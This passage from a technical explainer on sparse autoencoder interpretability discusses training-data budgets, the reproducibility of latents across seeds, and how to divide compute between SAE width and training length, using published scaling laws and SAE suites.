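Ghosh and colleagues argue that researchers should match the amount of data to the purpose. Their results support training on far fewer than 500 million activations for uses that depend on the SAE as a whole, such as comparing designs or trying out a pipeline. At 50 million, most average scores on Gemma were within about 0.01 of the reference for ReLU and within about 0.05 for BatchTopK. A shorter run may even work better for removing a broad concept, such as gender, with a wide BatchTopK or JumpReLU SAE.

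This case is weaker for work that depends on accurate reconstruction in a wide SAE, where a run on 5 million activations can double the damage to the model's predictions. Differences between designs may also change with the amount of data. On Qwen, the Matryoshka SAE in the table above had no advantage over JumpReLU on either test at 5 million activations, but it led clearly on both at 500 million. That lead is the main reason to choose Matryoshka, and a comparison using only short runs would have missed it.

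A claim about an individual latent needs more support, which a longer training run doesn't automatically provide. A researcher might report that a model has a feature for some concept because one latent responds to it, but an SAE trained from another seed may have no such latent, even after training on hundreds of millions of activations. To check, the researcher can train a second SAE with different starting weights and a different data order, look for a close counterpart to the latent, and read the texts on which each one fires.

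A finding that fails that check may still be true. If Gerasimov and colleagues are right, the concept may lie in a subspace that both runs cover with different latents. The researcher can test this by trying to rebuild the original direction from a few latents in the second SAE. If that works, the evidence supports a claim about the group of latents, but not about the original latent alone.

A latent that passes the check may still miss some cases of its concept. The training loss rewards absorption, so two independent runs could learn the same latent with the same gaps. Their agreement would show only that SAE training on that model produces the latent consistently.

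## Dividing a compute budget between width and training length

Doubling an SAE's width doubles the compute for each training step, and doubling its token budget doubles the number of steps. A fixed compute budget can therefore train a wide SAE on few tokens or a narrower one on more. One way to choose is to find the combination with the lowest error, although error is an imperfect guide to the quality of the latents. Training the SAE is also only part of the total compute.

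### The cost of a training run

For each activation, ordinary training does six large matrix multiplications. One calculates the latents' scores, one calculates the reconstruction, and the other four calculate gradients. Each takes n × d multiplications and about as many additions, so training on T tokens takes roughly this many operations:

$$C \approx 12\,n\,d\,T$$

For a given language model, d is fixed, so the training compute depends on n × T. With d = 4,096, training 32,768 latents on 640 million tokens takes about 10¹⁸ operations, and so does training 16,384 latents on 1.28 billion.

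With compute and k fixed, doubling the width halves the number of training tokens. It also spreads the k activations per token over twice as many latents, so the average latent fires a quarter as many times during training.

### Searching for the lowest error

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary results, describes an early search for the best way to divide compute between width and training steps. The researchers trained SAEs with many combinations of the two on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer, and noted which combination gave the lowest training loss for each amount of compute. Templeton and colleagues ran the same kind of sweep on Claude 3 Sonnet. The lowest loss fell roughly as a power law as compute increased. The best width and the best number of steps also grew roughly as power laws, with width growing somewhat faster. The team used this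 analysis to set the number of steps for their SAE with 34 million latents.

Because compute is proportional to width times steps, the exponents for width and steps must add to 1. If the exponent for width were 0.55, ten times the compute would allow 3.5 times as many latents and 2.8 times as many steps. Templeton and colleagues warn that the trend may change at higher budgets. They also used the same learning rate throughout the sweep, although the best rate depends on width, and Anthropic notes that tuning it together with width and steps might change the trends.

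Gao and colleagues did a similar search on GPT-4 and fitted this curve to the lowest error at each amount of compute:

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

L is the normalised error, and C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The curve gives these values over roughly the range they tested:

| C | Error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billionth | 0.41 | 59% |
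| 1 ten-millionth | 0.31 | 69% |
| 1 hundred-thousandth | 0.24 | 76% |

Ten times as much compute lowers the second term by 18%, and halving that term takes about 3,800 times as much compute. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's pretraining compute, so outsiders can use the exponent but can't convert C into a number of operations.

The curve levels off at an error of 0.09. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to fully trained SAEs levels off at 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.16 for k = 512. With unlimited compute, the best SAE would be extremely wide and fully trained, so both formulas should level off at the same error. They don't, so neither is reliable far beyond the tested range.

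The lowest error reachable with a given amount of compute, L(C), also depends more on the details of training than the error at convergence does. When Gao and colleagues changed the batch size or capped the size of the gradients, L(C) changed substantially, but the error of fully trained SAEs did not. The best division of compute for one training setup may therefore not be the best for another.

### Three comparisons at equal compute

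The Llama-3.1-8B experiments by Koriagin and colleagues include three pairs of SAEs with the same product of width and token budget. The table gives the best explained variance for each, with compute in units of 10¹⁸ operations.

| Compute | Trained on 1.28 billion tokens | Trained on 640 million tokens | Gain from width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16k latents, 65.3% | 32k latents, 68.0% | 2.7 points |
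| 2 | 32k latents, 68.1% | 64k latents, 70.0% | 1.9 points |
| 4 | 64k latents, 70.3% | 128k latents, 71.1% | 0.8 points |

The wider SAE did better in each comparison, but its advantage shrank as the SAEs grew, because the narrowest SAEs no longer needed the extra tokens while the widest still did.

With even less training, a wide SAE can explain less variance than a narrower one trained for longer. The 128k SAE explained 67.3% of the variance after 128 million tokens, less than the 32k SAE after 640 million. This comparison isn't quite equal, because the narrower SAE used 25% more compute.

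The scaling law that Koriagin and colleagues fitted can also be turned into a rule for dividing compute. If every activation is new, the law has one penalty that falls as width to the power −α and another that falls as the token budget to the power −β. Minimising their sum for a fixed n × T gives

$$n \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad T \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

With the fitted values, α = 0.486 and β = 0.477, the optimal width and number of training tokens both grow roughly as the square root of compute. The best ratio is about 2,000 tokens per latent. For 10¹⁸ operations, the optimum is roughly 100,000 latents and 200 million tokens. However, the law overestimates how well wide SAEs perform with little training, so the real optimum is probably a narrower SAE trained for longer.

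Training to convergence divides the budget differently. If the tokens needed grow as n^0.65, as Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, compute grows as n^1.65. The table shows how each approach would divide a tenfold increase in compute.

| Approach | Latents | Tokens or steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss, Anthropic's sweep | Somewhat more than 3.2 times | Somewhat less than 3.2 times |
| Lowest error, fitted Llama law | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |
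| Convergence, GPT-4 exponent | 4.0 times | 2.5 times |

These growth rates don't give the absolute number of tokens per latent. At least at the widths people have tested, an SAE trained to convergence still gets far more tokens per latent than one trained for the lowest error at the same budget.

Moving away from the best division often does little harm. At 10¹⁸ operations, the Llama law predicts that 64k latents trained on 320 million tokens would explain only 0.2 points less variance than the optimum. In one case Anthropic reports, halving the number of latents and training for twice as long changed both parts of the training loss, the squared error and the L1 penalty, by less than 1%, but reduced L0, the number of active latents per token, by 30%.

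### Is the lowest error the right goal?

Gao and colleagues object to dividing compute in this way. People train SAEs mainly for their latents, and reconstruction is only a means of learning them. Minimizing prediction loss makes more sense for language models, because people train them for their predictions. A wider SAE also has a looser information bottleneck, which makes comparing errors across widths unfair.

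A rough calculation suggests that the looser bottleneck explains only a small part of the drop in error from widening an SAE. With k = 32, doubling the width from 65,536 to 131,072 adds one bit to the index of each active latent, or 32 bits per token. The narrower SAE could use the same 32 bits to identify two more active latents, at 16 bits each. According to the GPT-4 formula for fully trained SAEs, the two extra latents would lower the error from 0.445 to 0.441, while doubling the width would lower it to 0.419.

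The other half of the objection is harder to answer, because a real improvement in reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean better latents. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained SAEs to convergence, which shows what each width can achieve but ignores how much compute it takes. They would ideally choose a token budget between the compute-optimal one and the one needed for convergence.

Two weeks before that paper appeared, Templeton and colleagues had partly defended using the loss. They found that, with a reasonable L1 penalty, SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, better L0 and fewer dead latents. But they had little confidence that their loss was the best possible measure.

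The three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet fit this only partly. The larger ones had lower losses but far more dead latents, so part of the compute used to train the largest SAE went to calculating activations for about 22 million latents that almost never fired.

In *SAEBench* (2025), wider SAEs usually had latents that were easier to describe, but they also had more absorption. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty, so some of the improvement in Anthropic's loss could come from it. Anthropic itself had warned that the link between loss and usefulness might not hold at sufficient scale. The loss is therefore a reasonable way to compare training methods at one width, but weak evidence for choosing one width over another.

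The three Llama pairs don't settle the question either, because no pair has feature scores for both SAEs. Koriagin and colleagues tested features only in SAEs trained on 640 million tokens, at widths up to 64k. The 2.7-point gain from using 32k latents instead of 16k shows that the wider SAE reconstructs better for the same compute, but not that its additional latents represent more of the model's features. Those latents could be splitting features that the narrower SAE already had, and each latent has had less training. A fair test would run the same feature tests on both SAEs in each pair, with several seeds and more than one value of k.

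### Running the language model

The product n × T leaves out the compute needed to produce the activations. A language model takes roughly two operations per weight to process a token, and an SAE at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B needs only the first half of the model, or about 8 billion operations per token. Training the SAE takes about 0.8 billion operations per token with 16k latents and 6.4 billion with 128k, so for a narrow SAE, most of the compute goes into running the language model.

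If every activation is new and only one SAE uses it, the approximate totals in units of 10¹⁸ operations are:

| Latents | Tokens | SAE training | Language model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 1.28 billion | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 32k | 640 million | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 64k | 1.28 billion | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| 128k | 640 million | 4 | 5 | 9 |

In both pairs, the wider SAE reconstructs better and uses between a third and a half less compute. Comparing only the compute used for SAE training therefore understates the advantage of width when the activations are generated for a single SAE.

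Researchers can reduce the cost of the language model by training several SAEs on the same activations, or by storing activations and using them repeatedly. Koriagin and colleagues give a formula for the saving from storage. If the SAE trains on N activations in total, of which U are different, the compute falls by a factor of

$$\frac{N\,(C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{SAE}})}{U\,C_{\text{gen}} + N\,C_{\text{SAE}}}$$

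where C_gen is the cost of generating one activation and C_SAE the cost of training on it once. Take the budget of 1.28 billion and the smallest sufficient number of unique activations, which is 20 million for 16k latents and 160 million for 128k. With the estimates above, the total falls about ninefold for the narrow SAE but only by half for the wide one. These are idealised figures, because Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running time, which also depends on how fast the stored activations can be read.

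Reusing activations reduces the compute needed for long training runs, because each additional pass requires only the SAE's own computation. This removes much of the advantage that wide, short runs have in the table.

### Storing the activations

Storage depends on the number of unique activations and on d. One residual-stream vector from Llama-3.1-8B takes 8 KiB at 16 bits per number, so 1.28 billion of them take 9.54 TiB. Koriagin and colleagues found 20 million unique activations sufficient for 16k latents. These take 152.6 GiB, which fits on an ordinary solid-state drive. The 160 million activations for 128k latents take 1.19 TiB.

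A wider SAE therefore takes more resources to supply with data as well as to train, even though storage doesn't depend directly on width. If disk space is short, researchers can generate fresh activations during training and discard them. They could also recompute the same small set on every pass, but this would save no language-model compute.

### Making each latent cheaper

In a TopK SAE with 131,072 latents and k = 32, only 0.02% of latents are active on a token, so ordinary matrix multiplication spends most of its time multiplying by zeros. Gao and colleagues wrote sparse kernels, GPU programs that skip the inactive latents. These work for five of the six multiplications but not the first, because the SAE has to score every latent to find the k largest. The kernels can therefore reduce compute by at most a factor of six.

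The remaining compute is still proportional to n × T. Sparse kernels therefore allow a larger SAE or a longer run, but you still have to choose between them. Very wide SAEs also need a lot of memory. Gao and colleagues had to divide their SAE with 16 million latents into 512 parts. They estimate that a simple implementation could have been ten times slower at the largest scales.

To reduce the compute needed for the first multiplication, an SAE has to avoid scoring every latent. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* does this by sending each activation to one of several small SAEs, called experts. With eight experts of 16,384 latents each, the SAE has 131,072 latents but scores only 16,384 of them per activation, after a small calculation to choose the expert. Gao and colleagues had suggested this kind of design as a way to train much larger SAEs.

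The drawback is that experts can't share latents. If a common feature occurs in activations sent to all eight experts, each expert needs its own copy. A Switch SAE can therefore have far fewer distinct features than latents, which matters when comparing it with an ordinary SAE of the same width.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reduces the number of weights per latent instead. Each decoder direction has only a few nonzero coordinates, in positions chosen at random before training, and the encoder uses the same weights. On Qwen2.5-3B, a version with seven nonzero coordinates per latent learned 293 times fewer decoder values than an ordinary SAE. Its loss recovered, measured against a baseline of zeroed activations, was 84% of the ordinary SAE's.

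That is a large loss of quality, because even poor reconstructions score high on this scale. If an ordinary SAE recovered 98%, keeping 84% of that would leave 82%. In the earlier Gemma-7B example, where one percentage point corresponded to 0.17 of loss, this 16-point drop would add about 2.7, more than the unmodified model's entire loss. Versions with more nonzero coordinates reconstruct better but save less. The paper's main experiments used a very small model and only 200,000 training tokens, so they are weak evidence of how the design would perform in a long run.

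Using less compute per latent doesn't reduce the amount of data an SAE needs. The average latent in a Switch SAE with 131,072 latents and k = 32 fires as often as in an ordinary SAE with the same size and k, and a rare feature is just as likely to be missing from the training set. As the compute per latent falls, running the language model and storing its activations take up a larger share of the budget.

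### What published SAEs use

The table compares the main published SAEs. A dash marks a figure that is missing or undisclosed.

| SAEs | Width | Expansion factor | Token budget | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16 million | – | 40 billion | Residual stream, one late layer |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million | – | – | Residual stream, middle layer |
| Gemma Scope | 16k to 1 million | 4.6 to 455 | 4 to 16 billion | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs |
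| Gemma Scope 2 | Includes 16k and 262k | – | – | Residual stream and other sites |
| Llama Scope | 32k and 128k | 8 and 32 | – | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs |
| *SAEBench*, Gemma 2 2B | 4k, 16k and 65k | 1.8, 7 and 28 | 500 million | Residual stream, layer 12 |
| Bloom's GPT-2 Small SAEs | 25k | 32 | 300 million | Residual stream, every layer |

There is no standard training length for SAEs, even on small models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained its SAEs for the small Pythia models on 8.2 billion tokens, about 27 times as many as Bloom used for GPT-2 Small.

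The number of tokens per latent varies even more. OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE had about 2,500, close to the 2,000 that minimises error in the Llama law. The match may be a coincidence, because the models and the values of k may differ, but it is consistent with this SAE never having reached convergence. Gemma Scope used about 15,000 tokens per latent at 1 million latents and 244,000 at 16k, so its narrow SAEs were trained on far more tokens per latent than would minimise error for their compute.

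Shortening those narrow runs would have saved little compute. At the same site, a Gemma Scope SAE with 1 million latents took about 256 times as much compute to train as one with 16k, because it has 64 times as many latents and trained on 4 times as many tokens. In a suite with several widths, the widest SAEs use most of the training compute, so their token budget needs the most careful planning.

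*SAEBench* trained every SAE on the same number of tokens, so its widest SAEs used 16 times as much compute as its narrowest. Its results therefore don't show which width is best for a fixed compute budget.

Learning rates complicate comparisons within a suite too. Llama Scope used the same rate for both widths, although the rule from Gao and colleagues would halve it for the SAEs with four times as many latents. Llama Scope also lowered the rate during the last fifth of training, which may have made the initial rate less important.

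Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs with widths of 16k and 262k for every model in a family whose largest member has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. Using the same widths makes SAEs easy to compare across models, but the expansion factor falls as the models grow, even though larger models tend to need more latents.

Anyone training a public suite of SAEs also has to divide compute among sites. He et al. trained 256 SAEs and transcoders, covering four sites in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers at two widths. Together these have about 172 billion encoder and decoder weights, more than 20 times as many as the language model. With the same number of weights, they could have trained a single SAE with about 21 million latents at one layer. That SAE might have found much rarer features there, but it would have been useless for studying how features change from layer to layer.
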